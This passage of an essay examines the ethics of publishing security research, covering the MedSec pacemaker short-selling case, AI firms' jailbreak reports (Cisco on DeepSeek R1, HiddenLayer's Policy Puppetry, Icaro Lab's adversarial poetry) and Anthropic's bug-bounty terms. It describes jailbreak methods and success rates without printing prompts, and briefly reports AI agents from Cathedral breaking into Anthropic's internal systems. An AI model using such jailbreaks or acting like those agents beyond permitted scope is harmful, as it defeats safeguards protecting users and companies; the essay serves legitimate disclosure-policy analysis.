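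Under this approach, jailbreak researchers can take advice about removing a prompt or notifying a company without treating it as an accusation, and a reviewer may raise a doubt more readily when it won't automatically lead to rejection. But the programme committee can accept the paper and ignore the advice. Readers might never learn of the disagreement, because authors decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper, and they have little reason to do so if the reviewer called the paper dangerous. SIGCOMM's statement on Encore gave its readers more information, even if few people who downloaded the preprint saw it.

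### Ninety-eight days

A conference takes months to decide on a paper, but authors can make their work public before then. USENIX allowed them to post a preprint, give talks and disclose flaws to companies or the public during the review. It asked only that they avoid publicity that seemed intended to tell the reviewers who they were. The schedule for the second cycle of 2026 was as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Days since submission | What happened |
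|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 0 | Authors submitted papers and could post preprints |
| 17 March | 40 | The first rejections went out |
| 16 April | 70 | Authors could begin their formal reply to the reviews |
| 14 May | 98 | The chairs announced their decisions |
| 28 May | 112 | Deadline for approval of required changes |
| 12 August | 188 | The conference published the papers |

The 98 days are more than twice the median of 42 days that university boards took for a full review in 2022, though the comparison is a little unfair because conference reviewers also have to judge the science. The process is not getting faster, as USENIX has scheduled 100 days for each cycle of its 2027 conference.

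Suppose the security firm with the jailbreak had told all eight chatbot makers on 4 February, submitted its paper the next day and immediately posted a preprint containing the prompts. It would have met USENIX's expectation that makers be notified before submission, but by only one day. Five of the makers needed 30 days to block the prompts and would have finished on 6 March, before the conference sent out any decisions. If the chairs had rejected the paper as too dangerous on 14 May, the preprint would still have been online, and the prompts would still have worked on the other three makers' chatbots.

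If the firm had waited, the committee could have asked it to remove the prompts from the paper before the final files were due in June, and no reader would have seen them on 12 August. The committee's control over publication therefore depends on the authors keeping the paper private for half a year.

The committee still has some influence over authors who post a preprint before review. USENIX warns that announcing a flaw before anyone can fix it exposes people to harm, so a committee could treat a reckless preprint as a reason to reject the paper. Rejection would matter to a doctoral student who needs the publication, but less to a company that mainly wants publicity, because the preprint has already provided it.

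Conferences could go further and forbid authors to post working attacks until the ethics review is over. The ban would have to cover every attack paper from the day of submission, because reviewers need weeks to flag a paper, and by then the preprint may have been online for a month. Most authors would have done nothing wrong, and some would have good reasons to publish quickly, such as warning users about a method criminals were already using. A narrower rule that let authors post their findings immediately, but not the prompts, would avoid most of these drawbacks.

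## MedSec and the pacemaker flaws of 2016: research sold to a short seller

A conference can influence only researchers who want it to publish their work. In August 2016 the security firm MedSec announced flaws in heart implants through an investment firm that had bet on the manufacturer's share price falling. No board or committee saw the research first. Regulators later confirmed the flaws, so the lasting dispute is about how MedSec published them.

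### The deal with Muddy Waters

MedSec spent about a year and a half testing pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. It compared four large manufacturers and judged the products of St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, by far the least secure. St. Jude's patients usually also received a transmitter called Merlin@home, which collected data from the implant and sent it to the company. MedSec bought some second-hand transmitters and concluded that an attacker could use the system to make an implant malfunction or drain its battery.

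A security firm would normally have reported the flaws privately to the manufacturer. St. Jude had an email address for such reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy*. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, whose head, Carson Block, already knew MedSec's founder. Block later told the magazine Worth that he had long worried about poor security, but that he "can only do something if there are economics that justify it".

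Muddy Waters is a short seller. It borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender, so it profits if the price has fallen. Muddy Waters licensed MedSec's research, hired the firm as a consultant and promised it payment linked to the profits on the investment. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said the deal was partly a way to recover the cost of the research, according to the Daily Herald's *Hackers profit by betting against insecure companies on Wall Street*.

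Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August and disclosed the bet and the payment. Bone said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the Department of Homeland Security first learned of the report that day.

### What the payment rewarded

The arrangement gave MedSec a reason to announce the flaws without warning St. Jude first. If St. Jude had fixed them before the announcement, its share price would probably have moved very little, and MedSec would have earned less. A bug bounty, by contrast, pays the finder for telling the company. August was also a sensitive time for St. Jude's investors because Abbott Laboratories had agreed in April to buy the company for $25 billion and the sale was not complete.

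The firms also stood to gain if the flaws looked severe, because a recall hurts a share price more than a software update does. Muddy Waters wrote at the start of its report, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, that there was a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years. The forecast assumed a recall of products that had brought in 46% of the company's revenue in 2015. These included a third kind of implant, for cardiac resynchronization, which Muddy Waters admitted MedSec had not tested. Muddy Waters reasoned that these implants probably had similar flaws because they worked with the same transmitters.

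The report called the transmitters "keys to the castle", predicted that courts would find St. Jude grossly negligent, and said "low level hackers" could apparently exploit the main flaws. Further down, it said the firms knew of no imminent threat to patients.

Investors could discount such language because they knew who was paying for it, but heart patients were reading it too. The report cited Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist who had stopped implanting St. Jude's devices and was telling patients to unplug their transmitters. It disclosed that Nayak sat on MedSec's board. Unplugging a transmitter also has risks, because doctors use the data to notice problems. Thomas Crawford, a cardiologist at the University of Michigan, advised patients to keep using their devices, noting that home monitoring reduces harmful events and, in some studies, deaths. The FDA also told patients to continue as before.

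MedSec and Muddy Waters withheld the technical details that an attacker would need. This protected patients but also made the claims hard to check, which matters more when those making the claims profit if people believe them quickly. The shares fell within hours, but the FDA did not confirm any of the flaws until 9 January 2017, 137 days later. A short seller can take its profit long before then, even if the claim turns out to be false.

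### Denial, lawsuit and the Michigan test

St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% on 25 August (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*) and closed nearly 5% down (Newmarker, 2016, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*). The next day they lost another 3% before trading halted, then recovered that loss after St. Jude published a longer reply calling the report false and misleading.

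Muddy Waters responded with a video that it said showed an attack on a pacemaker. According to its rebuttal, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, it also published an analysis by a former CIA polygrapher, who found signs of "deception" throughout St. Jude's statement. Such an analysis is not evidence about a pacemaker, though it might help keep a share price down.

On 30 August, a team of security researchers and a cardiologist challenged part of the evidence in the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). Muddy Waters had printed a screenshot of error messages as proof that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. The team got the same messages from a new defibrillator of the same model without attacking it, because the device displays them whenever its wires are not connected to a heart. Kevin Fu, who led the team,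 said that Muddy Waters's report was inconclusive but not necessarily false. Muddy Waters replied that the team had not tried to recreate the attack shown in the firm's video. The researchers had no financial ties to either side, although Fu had co-founded a company that works on medical device security.

St. Jude sued on 7 September, when its shares were about 4% lower than before the report. According to MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016), it accused the two firms of spreading false information to manipulate its stock and also named Block, Bone and Nayak as defendants. Its chief executive said the company wanted to stop people from profiting "by trying to frighten patients and caregivers".

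The defendants then hired the security firm Bishop Fox, which supported their claims in a 53-page report that October (TimesLIVE, *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked*, 2016). The cryptographer Matthew Green later wrote in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that he had gone to Miami that autumn with a team that independently validated some of the flaws. By late October, Muddy Waters and MedSec were also running a website called Profits Over Patients, which included a video with ominous music (Crotti, *Muddy Waters, MedSec Again Attack St. Jude Over Cybersecurity*, 2016). The parties quietly settled the lawsuit in February 2018 (Medtech Insight, *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*), so the court never decided whose account was accurate.

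### What the regulators found

The FDA and Homeland Security confirmed in January 2017 that the transmitter had a flaw, and St. Jude, which Abbott had just bought, released a fix. The FDA did not announce an update to the pacemakers' firmware (their built-in software) until 29 August 2017, a year after the report. The government's advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), credited MedSec with finding three flaws and scored them 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 on the industry's ten-point severity scale.

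The update applied to 465,000 pacemakers implanted in the United States. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, called this the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity. No patient had to have a pacemaker removed. The American Hospital Association (2017) said that a doctor or nurse could install the update in about three minutes, and that there were no known reports of the flaws harming patients. A failed installation could, in the worst case, stop a pacemaker from working. CISA therefore passed on advice that doctors weigh the update for each patient, and consider installing it in a place with emergency equipment if the patient depended on the pacemaker. Abbott extended the update to defibrillators in April 2018, though some older models could not accept it.

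| Subject | Muddy Waters' report, August 2016 | What happened or what regulators said |
|---|---|---|
| Skill an attacker needs | "Low level hackers" could apparently exploit key flaws | "High skill", according to CISA |
| Repair | A recall, with at least two years of work | A transmitter fix after 137 days and a three-minute pacemaker update after a year |
| Sales | A probable halt for at least two years | No halt by January 2017; new pacemakers included the update from August 2017 |
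| Home transmitters | MedSec's adviser told patients to unplug them | The FDA told patients to keep using them |

The two descriptions of an attacker's skill may not entirely conflict, because breaking into a transmitter could be easier than controlling an implant. MedSec was right that the devices had serious flaws, but Muddy Waters was mostly wrong about the commercial consequences, since Abbott completed the purchase for roughly the $25 billion it had agreed to before the report. The regulators' findings did not vindicate the disputed screenshot, because a device can be insecure even if one picture of an attack on it is unconvincing.

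### Would St. Jude have buried a private report?

Bone's main defence was that St. Jude would have hushed up a private warning. She pointed to a 2014 Reuters report that Homeland Security was investigating the company's products. This was fairly weak evidence, because the department was examining several manufacturers at the time and an investigation alone does not establish fault.

Much better evidence appeared after MedSec had made its decision. In February 2017 FDA inspectors spent ten days at St. Jude's site in California, and in April the agency sent a warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). The letter revealed that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated April 2014, and had not carried its findings accurately into the company's own risk ratings. St. Jude had rated its remaining risks as acceptable when, according to the assessment, it had not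 adequately controlled several of them. It had therefore mishandled a private warning that it had paid for, more than two years before MedSec went public.

The same letter described how the company had handled a defect that drained some defibrillators' batteries. In November 2014 the company told its managers and medical advisers that no death was directly related to the defect, and left out a death it had already investigated. The omission makes Bone's fear of a cover-up more plausible, although the defect had nothing to do with hacking.

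Abbott's behaviour gave the two firms another argument. In May 2017 Muddy Waters posted a paragraph from Abbott's proposed settlement. The paragraph would have barred Muddy Waters from telling the FDA or Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices unless subpoenaed, and even then only after giving Abbott 14 days' notice. Abbott confirmed that the paragraph was genuine, but told the *Star Tribune* that the next sentence disclaimed any wish to interfere with a government inquiry (*Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*, 2017).

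Publicity seems to have hurried the company. It began to release a transmitter fix on 7 December 2016, 104 days after the report. The FDA found that the company had released the fix outside its own safety procedures, without confirming that it had finished checking whether the fix worked and did not harm the device. The company approved the formal request for corrective action only on 7 February 2017, the day the inspectors arrived.

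All this supports MedSec's claim that St. Jude had neglected earlier warnings. But MedSec had options besides telling St. Jude alone or telling the stock market. It could have taken the findings to the FDA, as Fu had done with flaws in other implants. It could also have given both the agency and the company a deadline and published when it expired, which would have prevented anyone from burying the report. Suzanne Schwartz, who led the FDA's work on device security, said that disclosures like MedSec's were not favourable to improving medical devices.

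MedSec could reply that Homeland Security had been looking at St. Jude since 2014 and the flaws were still there. Bone also argued that patients had a right to know about the risk from their own implants, and a reviewer who starts from individual rights would take that seriously. But patients could do little about the risk in August 2016 because no fix was available, and some of the advice they received might have made them less safe.

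### No board to consult

Macnish and van der Ham (2020) give the fullest ethical analysis of the case in *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice*. They contrast MedSec with Encore, a censorship study whose researchers at least approached two university review boards. Private firms usually have no such board and no tradition of asking for ethical advice, and no rule required MedSec to seek any. The US rules on human subjects would not have required a review either, since MedSec tested second-hand equipment with private money.

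Financial law had a similar gap. Macnish and van der Ham point out that the bet was not insider trading, because MedSec had not used information available only inside St. Jude. Chris Wysopal, of the security company Veracode, told the Washington Post that no regulation covered the activity.

Macnish and van der Ham do not decide whether MedSec should have made the deal. They think it had weak grounds for expecting St. Jude to respond slowly, and they worry that the money compromised its independence. But they also note that companies have responded to private reports with delays and legal threats, that independent researchers have to earn a living, and that manufacturers may ignore security until it costs them money. They recommend a code of conduct with real penalties, as in medicine, where doctors can lose the right to practise for unethical behaviour. This would be harder to arrange in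 security, which, they acknowledge, has no such system of enforcement. They also leave open whether the code should forbid researchers to profit from a falling share price, the most important question in MedSec's case.

MedSec had the skill to find the flaws and was right about them, but it was a poor judge of when to publish and how alarming to sound, because its income could depend on both decisions. A reviewer with no stake in the share price could have accepted every confirmed finding and still insisted on notifying the FDA first, keeping the revenue forecast out of the safety warning, and telling patients to leave their transmitters plugged in.

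Bone said MedSec had no plans for another such deal, but investors were interested. Bloomberg's *The New Short* reported that two consultants on medical device security received more than 40 enquiries after the trade. Someone who found a jailbreak in a listed company's chatbot could also offer it to a short seller. A firm that publishes jailbreaks to attract customers has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

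## AI security firms that judge their own jailbreak publications

An AI security firm can profit from a jailbreak just by publishing it, whereas MedSec needed a short seller to profit from its findings. These firms sell tests of AI models, or software that monitors a chatbot and blocks attacks, and news that a famous model has failed gives customers a reason to buy either. The firm usually decides alone whether the report is safe to publish, and can post it online the same day.

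Three reports from 2025 show how firms have used this freedom. Cisco, best known for network equipment, published a test of one Chinese model. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, published a jailbreak with its prompts. Icaro Lab, a joint project of the Italian company DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome, published a jailbreak study but withheld the prompts.

### What the firms' written policies cover

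Several firms have written disclosure policies, mostly along the lines of ordinary software security. Under HiddenLayer's undated *Responsible disclosure policy*, the firm publishes a flaw 60 days after discovering it, so a company that hears about it late has less time to fix it. If the company does not respond within 15 days, the period drops to 45 days, and HiddenLayer may publish even sooner if it thinks the harm could be severe. The firm sets stricter rules for people who find flaws in its own products, who must report them within 24 hours and give HiddenLayer at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else.

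SplxAI, another AI security firm, promises a 90-day disclosure period in its *Responsible disclosure policy* and tells its staff not to mix disclosure with sales. It says its disclosure team operates independently, though the team belongs to the firm's own research group. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company does so, Trail of Bits waits another 30 days before publishing the details. CLS Labs, a much smaller firm, expressly covers flaws in widely used AI models and typically allows 90 days.

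These policies mostly settle when a firm will publish. Neither HiddenLayer nor SplxAI mentions jailbreaks, explains who decides whether to publish a working prompt, or requires anyone outside the firm to read a report first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software, goes a little further. A second engineer reviews each report and a programme manager keeps records. Both work for OpenAI, but the person who found the flaw doesn't decide alone.

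### Cisco's 50 prompts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news because its R1 model seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost. On 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of the model's safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. They ran an automated attack with each of 50 harmful requests picked at random from HarmBench, a standard collection, and all 50 attacks succeeded. Cisco called the results alarming and suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened the model's safety.

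Cisco also reported that the attack worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time on the other rival models, according to SecurityWeek. The 36% was for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. The last column below shows how precise such figures can be with 50 prompts.

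| Model | Successful attacks out of 50 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Worst of the rivals | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

A sample of 50 is plenty to show that this attack worked far better on R1 than on o1. It is too small to show that R1 was the worst model, because only two answers separated it from the next-worst. A model that blocked 6% of such attacks would still fail to block 50 in a row about one time in 20. The test can't establish whether o1 was safer than Claude, and it is even weaker evidence of why the models' results differed. Cisco compared finished models that differed in many ways besides training cost, and one of R1's rivals did almost as badly.

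The press coverage left out most of this. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this kind of test so far. Cisco had chosen a model that was already in the news, at a time when many companies were deciding whether to use it. The choice was a public service but also good marketing, since Cisco had announced AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI models, earlier the same month.

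Publication probably endangered nobody, because the requests came from a collection that researchers already used. A reviewer would have had little reason to stop the report but could have asked for a more careful headline. In 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI presented a similar result better after testing a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reported that the model blocked every harmful request made directly, but that attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Together, these figures show that the safeguards stop casual users but rarely stop someone who knows a jailbreak. The similar result from a nonprofit also suggests that Cisco's very high figure was not just a sales pitch, though FAR.AI tested a different model.

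### HiddenLayer prints its prompts

On 24 April 2025 HiddenLayer announced a jailbreak it called Policy Puppetry. Its report, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 models from eight companies and marks the jailbreak as effective on every one, three of them after minor adjustments. The report does not say how many attempts were made or how many succeeded, so a "Yes" could mean that the jailbreak worked every time or once in 50 attempts. One success may be enough to prove that a flaw exists, but 21 identical answers make the models look equally weak. The researchers found that the more advanced reasoning models resisted slightly better.

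A customer who believes that every model is equally unsafe can't get protection by switching models and has to look elsewhere. HiddenLayer recommended its own product as protection and included a picture of it detecting the new attack. So its customers had a defence on the day of publication, when many other people did not.

HiddenLayer also printed complete working prompts in the report and gave no reason for doing so, even though it warned that anyone with a keyboard could now ask a model how to enrich uranium or make anthrax. Either printing the prompts was reckless or the warning was exaggerated. In an online discussion, *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, one commenter argued that a model with bomb instructions is no more dangerous than a library book that contains them. Another replied that developers who can't stop a model from saying something may also fail to stop it from doing something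 harmful. That is a good reason to publish the finding, which HiddenLayer could have done without printing the prompts.

Five days later, in HiddenLayer's *Universal Bypass Discovery*, Sestito (2025) presented the finding to customers without example prompts and invited them to request a product demonstration. Sestito argued that customers needed outside monitoring because AI developers would find the flaw extremely difficult to fix.

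Neither post mentions any warning to the eight companies. The second calls GPT-4.1 "newly announced", so OpenAI can hardly have had 60 days' notice about that model. HiddenLayer might have described the method to OpenAI earlier, since it first found that the jailbreak worked on an older OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's undated policy may also be newer than the report, and it allows faster publication of severe flaws. But publishing early protects people only if someone can act on the information, and HiddenLayer believed the developers mostly could not.

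HiddenLayer organized its publicity well. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) appeared on the day of the announcement with comments from four people at HiddenLayer, including the chief executive, who said it was critical for companies and governments to adopt dedicated AI security products. The article describes no independent test. HiddenLayer also promoted Forbes' version, *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025), on its own website, and two weeks later senior staff presented the finding in a webinar. In *Policy Puppetry* (2025), sushantvema, an engineer who attended, wrote of already having doubts about AI agents and now worrying about ordinary chatbots too.

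Printing the prompts did have one real advantage. Anyone could try them, including a customer who wanted to know whether HiddenLayer was exaggerating.

### Icaro Lab withholds its poems

That November, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) that models often answer harmful requests written as poems. They wrote 20 such poems and tried each on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. They also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%. Three AI models judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

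This is much better evidence than HiddenLayer offered, and it includes results that weaken the paper's headline claims. The title includes the word "universal", but the success rate of the 20 poems ranged from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the 1,200 plain requests but 0.6% of the poetic versions. The abstract emphasizes a rise in unsafe answers of up to 18 times, a figure from a single model. The rise across all 25 models was about fivefold, and the researchers put it at up to three times in the introduction.

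The paper has other inconsistencies. Its text gives a success rate of 45% to 55% for Anthropic's models, while its table shows 10%, 35% and 45%. The researchers write that people checked 5% of the answers, but later describe a check of 600 out of about 60,000, which is 1%. These mistakes don't undermine the main finding, since they are far too small to explain the rise from 8% to 43%, but a careful outside reader would probably have caught them in an afternoon.

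Icaro Lab printed a harmless poem about baking in place of the real jailbreak poems. The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share and that writing them was "probably easier than one might think", according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Euronews (2025) also reported that they withheld the poems because others could easily replicate them. But if the poems are easy to write, an attacker who has read the headline can write some, and the secrecy mostly affects people who want to check the result.

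Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist, made a similar objection in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* on Schneier on Security, writing that the researchers "should release their data". A reader replied by citing harsher criticism from the writer David Gerard, who had called the paper an advert in the shape of a paper. The reader was not sure that the researchers deserved this, but pointed out that most of them had ties to DEXAI.

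Seven of the ten authors listed DEXAI as an affiliation, and six of those seven also listed a university. The paper acknowledges Italian public funding but has no statement about commercial interests. MLex describes DEXAI as an AI safety evaluation company and reports that the researchers thought leading AI companies were falling short of the EU AI Act's standards. In the paper, they urge regulators to require extra tests like their own. They may well be right that the usual tests miss too much, but a company that sells evaluations would benefit if regulators agreed.

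Unlike HiddenLayer, the researchers say they warned the companies before publication. Matteo Prandi told The Verge that they had informed all of them, as well as the police, which was required because of some of the material the models had produced. The companies that replied did not seem very concerned, according to techyes' *Ai chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*, a copy of the Verge article. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that only Anthropic had responded, so others may have replied later. The paper does not mention these warnings, and neither article gives their date, so an outsider can't tell how much notice the companies had.

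The lab did not state its publication rule until January 2026, in a second study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). It would release neither prompts nor outputs, but other researchers could request access, which the lab would grant "solely at our discretion". The study tested 40 stories on 26 models and reported a success rate of 71.3%. The paper attributes this figure to all 40 stories in some places and to the ten most successful ones in others. The ten best would have a higher rate than the full set, and outsiders cannot determine which group the figure describes without the data.

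Four months later, the lab released more detail. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) stated that they were not publishing a reusable set of attacks, but their appendix included the instructions for producing poetic prompts that the first paper had only described. They wrote that they had included sensitive details only as far as the science needed. That may be a fair judgement, especially after six months, but they did not explain why they now thought it right to publish the instructions. They also repeated the comparison on a model outside the original 25 and found a similar effect, with unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests and 47% of poems. Several of them had also worked on the first paper, so this was not an outside check.

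### Opposite decisions, similar interests

| | HiddenLayer, April 2025 | Icaro Lab, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 21 | 25 |
| Main result | Effective on all 21, three after adjustments | 62% of answers to 20 poems unsafe |
| Number of attempts | Not given | 500 with the poems, about 60,000 in the larger test |
| Working prompts | Printed | Withheld |
| Warning to the companies | None mentioned | All of them, according to the researchers |
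| Commercial interest | Own product recommended | Affiliation listed, no statement of interests |

One organisation printed its prompts and the other kept them secret, and each decision suited the organisation that made it. Printing the prompts makes them easy to pass around and proves that the jailbreak works. Keeping them secret makes a finding sound more dangerous and protects it from people who might fail to reproduce it. A disinterested researcher could have had good reasons for either decision, so neither shows bad faith, but neither is evidence that the firm weighed the public interest carefully.

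Commercial firms sometimes publish undramatic results. In 2026 Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, reported a jailbreak that succeeded between 0.5% and 15.7% of the time, depending on the model. Kien Do also named providers that already blocked it and explained what the others needed to check.

### The case for letting firms decide

Speed is the best argument for self-assessment. USENIX Security took 98 days to decide on a paper in 2026. A wait that long would have delayed a January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1 until May, when it would have been much less useful. Delay is even more harmful if criminals are already using a jailbreak.

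Firms also have expertise that most boards lack. Their staff attack models every day and can test 20 or more at once, so they may know better than anyone whether a technique is new. Firms have reputations to protect too, since one that keeps warning of catastrophes that never happen should eventually lose customers. Those customers are often technically skilled and can try a published jailbreak on their own chatbots.

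Customers are much better at punishing false claims than dangerous ones. Someone who buys protection from HiddenLayer suffers if the product doesn't work, but very little if a stranger uses a published prompt against an unprotected chatbot. A dangerous publication may even increase demand for the product. Reputational damage is also slow and depends on people noticing mistakes. Icaro Lab's paper attracted international coverage within weeks despite its inconsistencies.

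Self-assessment is therefore reasonable for a report like Cisco's, which revealed little that an attacker could use, but it is hard to defend when a firm wants to publish working prompts for models that other people rely on.

### Which safeguard would help most

The simplest safeguard is a statement of commercial interest. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, from the AI research centre TAIRC, proposes that evaluators also disclose who chose them, who pays them, who controls publication and how they settle disagreements. Such disclosure would help most with a body like Icaro Lab, because readers may notice the university and overlook the company. It would have added little to HiddenLayer's report, which openly recommended the firm's product. MedSec also disclosed its payment, but patients still received alarming advice.

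A published record of the decision would be more useful. The firm would state what it considered releasing, what it withheld and why, and who decided. Outsiders could then compare those reasons with what the firm did later. Icaro Lab, for example, released instructions it had previously withheld. But the firm writes the record itself, and even a long one can omit the most important fact, which is whether anyone who assessed the work was in a position to object. In March 2026 the Failure-First project, which automates attacks on AI models, published a detailed report on the ethics of such work. The project had rated a set of its own attacks at 10 out of 12 for the risk of misuse, and the report proposed a five-level scheme for disclosing attacks. Its opening pages identify the writer only as "this author", and two of the colleagues it cites, Rose Tyler and Clara Oswald, have the names of characters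 from *Doctor Who*. They may be AI systems or people using pseudonyms, so a reader can't tell whether anyone who assessed the work could have objected.

Failure-First makes a good argument for warning the affected companies before publication. Attackers often need only the general idea of a jailbreak, while defenders need the details to build and test a defence, so a firm should give the companies its prompts even if it hides them from everyone else. HiddenLayer had evidently made its own product recognize the attack before it published, so developers might have added a similar filter with a few weeks' warning. However, Piao and colleagues found that many companies have no channel for such reports, and others may not reply. A warning also would not correct an exaggerated figure in the publication.

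A named outside reader would probably help most, because the same person could examine both the claims and the decision to publish. This reader would see the whole report before release, including anything the firm planned to withhold, and would promise to keep that material confidential. Schneier's objection to Icaro Lab would be much weaker if a respected researcher had tried the poems and confirmed the results. Such a reader could also have asked Cisco for confidence intervals, and asked HiddenLayer how many attempts it made and why it needed to print the prompts.

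The arrangement would take a few days and require the firm to pay a modest fee. The fee is its weak point, since a reader who wants more work may learn to approve everything. Firms could reduce that risk by choosing someone with a secure job elsewhere, such as a university researcher, and by agreeing in advance to publish the reader's objections alongside the report. The reader could not block publication, but a firm that wants good publicity would hesitate to print prompts beneath a signed statement that it should have left them out.

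## Bug-bounty terms: Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic in 2026

Security firms that publish jailbreaks mostly follow rules they wrote themselves, but in a bug bounty the company under attack writes the rules. The company usually promises not to take researchers to court if they follow those rules (a "safe harbor"), and it also decides afterwards whether they complied.

In October 2026 Anthropic accused Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme. Cathedral had used AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic's terms are fairly clear about how researchers should behave inside its systems, but they give much less guidance on what the public should be told about a break-in.

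### What researchers agree to

Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that passes researchers' reports to companies. The terms it posted there on 7 May 2026 begin with practical rules and end with legal ones. OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023 on a rival platform, Bugcrowd.

A bounty's scope determines which systems researchers may test and which flaws count. Anthropic wants reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code. It normally won't pay for physical break-ins, attacks that need an insider's help, or scams aimed at its staff. Some exclusions affect only the reward, but the terms forbid several kinds of attack outright, including scams aimed at staff and attempts to overload a service.

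The rules on methods help Anthropic tell researchers from criminals. Researchers must open accounts with an email address from HackerOne and mark their traffic with their username. They may not attack anyone else's account or use tools that generate heavy traffic. The terms do not specifically forbid AI agents, but researchers must check every flaw themselves and supply a working demonstration. Anthropic may dismiss AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

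The strictest rules concern data. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They should not read messages or other stored information, and if they come across any by accident, they must say so in their report. They may not download or keep anything. A researcher can often comply by breaking into a second account of their own, but that is harder in a payroll system, where every record belongs to somebody else.

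A report must contain enough detail for Anthropic to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days and to keep the researcher's name confidential unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. If another company has to fix the flaw and Anthropic coordinates the fix, the reward is $100, at Anthropic's discretion. Researchers may not demand money as a condition of revealing what they found.

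In its bug-bounty terms, Anthropic says that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or any third party until it confirms in writing that they may. The terms set no deadline for this confirmation. Under its own programme, OpenAI also required confidentiality until it authorized release, but it aimed to do so within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

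*URGENT*, a researcher's draft on Bugcrowd's website, describes the effect of such a rule. The researcher reported that an AI system had leaked another person's medical information. Until OpenAI approved anything further in writing, the researcher could tell the public only that they had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award", which doesn't mention a leak. This is the researcher's own account, and OpenAI may have given approval later, since the draft is now public.

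OpenAI has more freedom when it finds the flaw, because its policy on other companies' software lets it publish without the vendor's consent. OpenAI (2025) also publishes records of some security flaws that outsiders find in its own products on the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

The last major clause is the safe harbor, which covers only good-faith research. HackerOne defines good faith roughly as testing only to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who meet its conditions, but reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether they acted in good faith. It also excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. The rules in force when a researcher reports a flaw continue to apply to that flaw, even if Anthropic later changes them.

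### Separate terms for jailbreaks

The security bounty expressly excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic asks researchers to report them by email instead, but its *Voluntary commitments* page gives a different address for this. The safe harbor covers research that follows the bounty's terms, so it is unclear whether it protects a researcher who emails a jailbreak.

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through smaller programmes. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as chemical or biological weapons. It invited the participants and gave them access to safeguards it had not yet released. The following year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar test of updated classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic now lists separate bounties for classifiers and for ordinary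 security.

These programmes handle timing better than a conference can. If a researcher breaks a filter before its release, Anthropic can repair it before any customer depends on it. But Anthropic chooses both the participants and the target, so it also chooses which weaknesses outsiders will look for.

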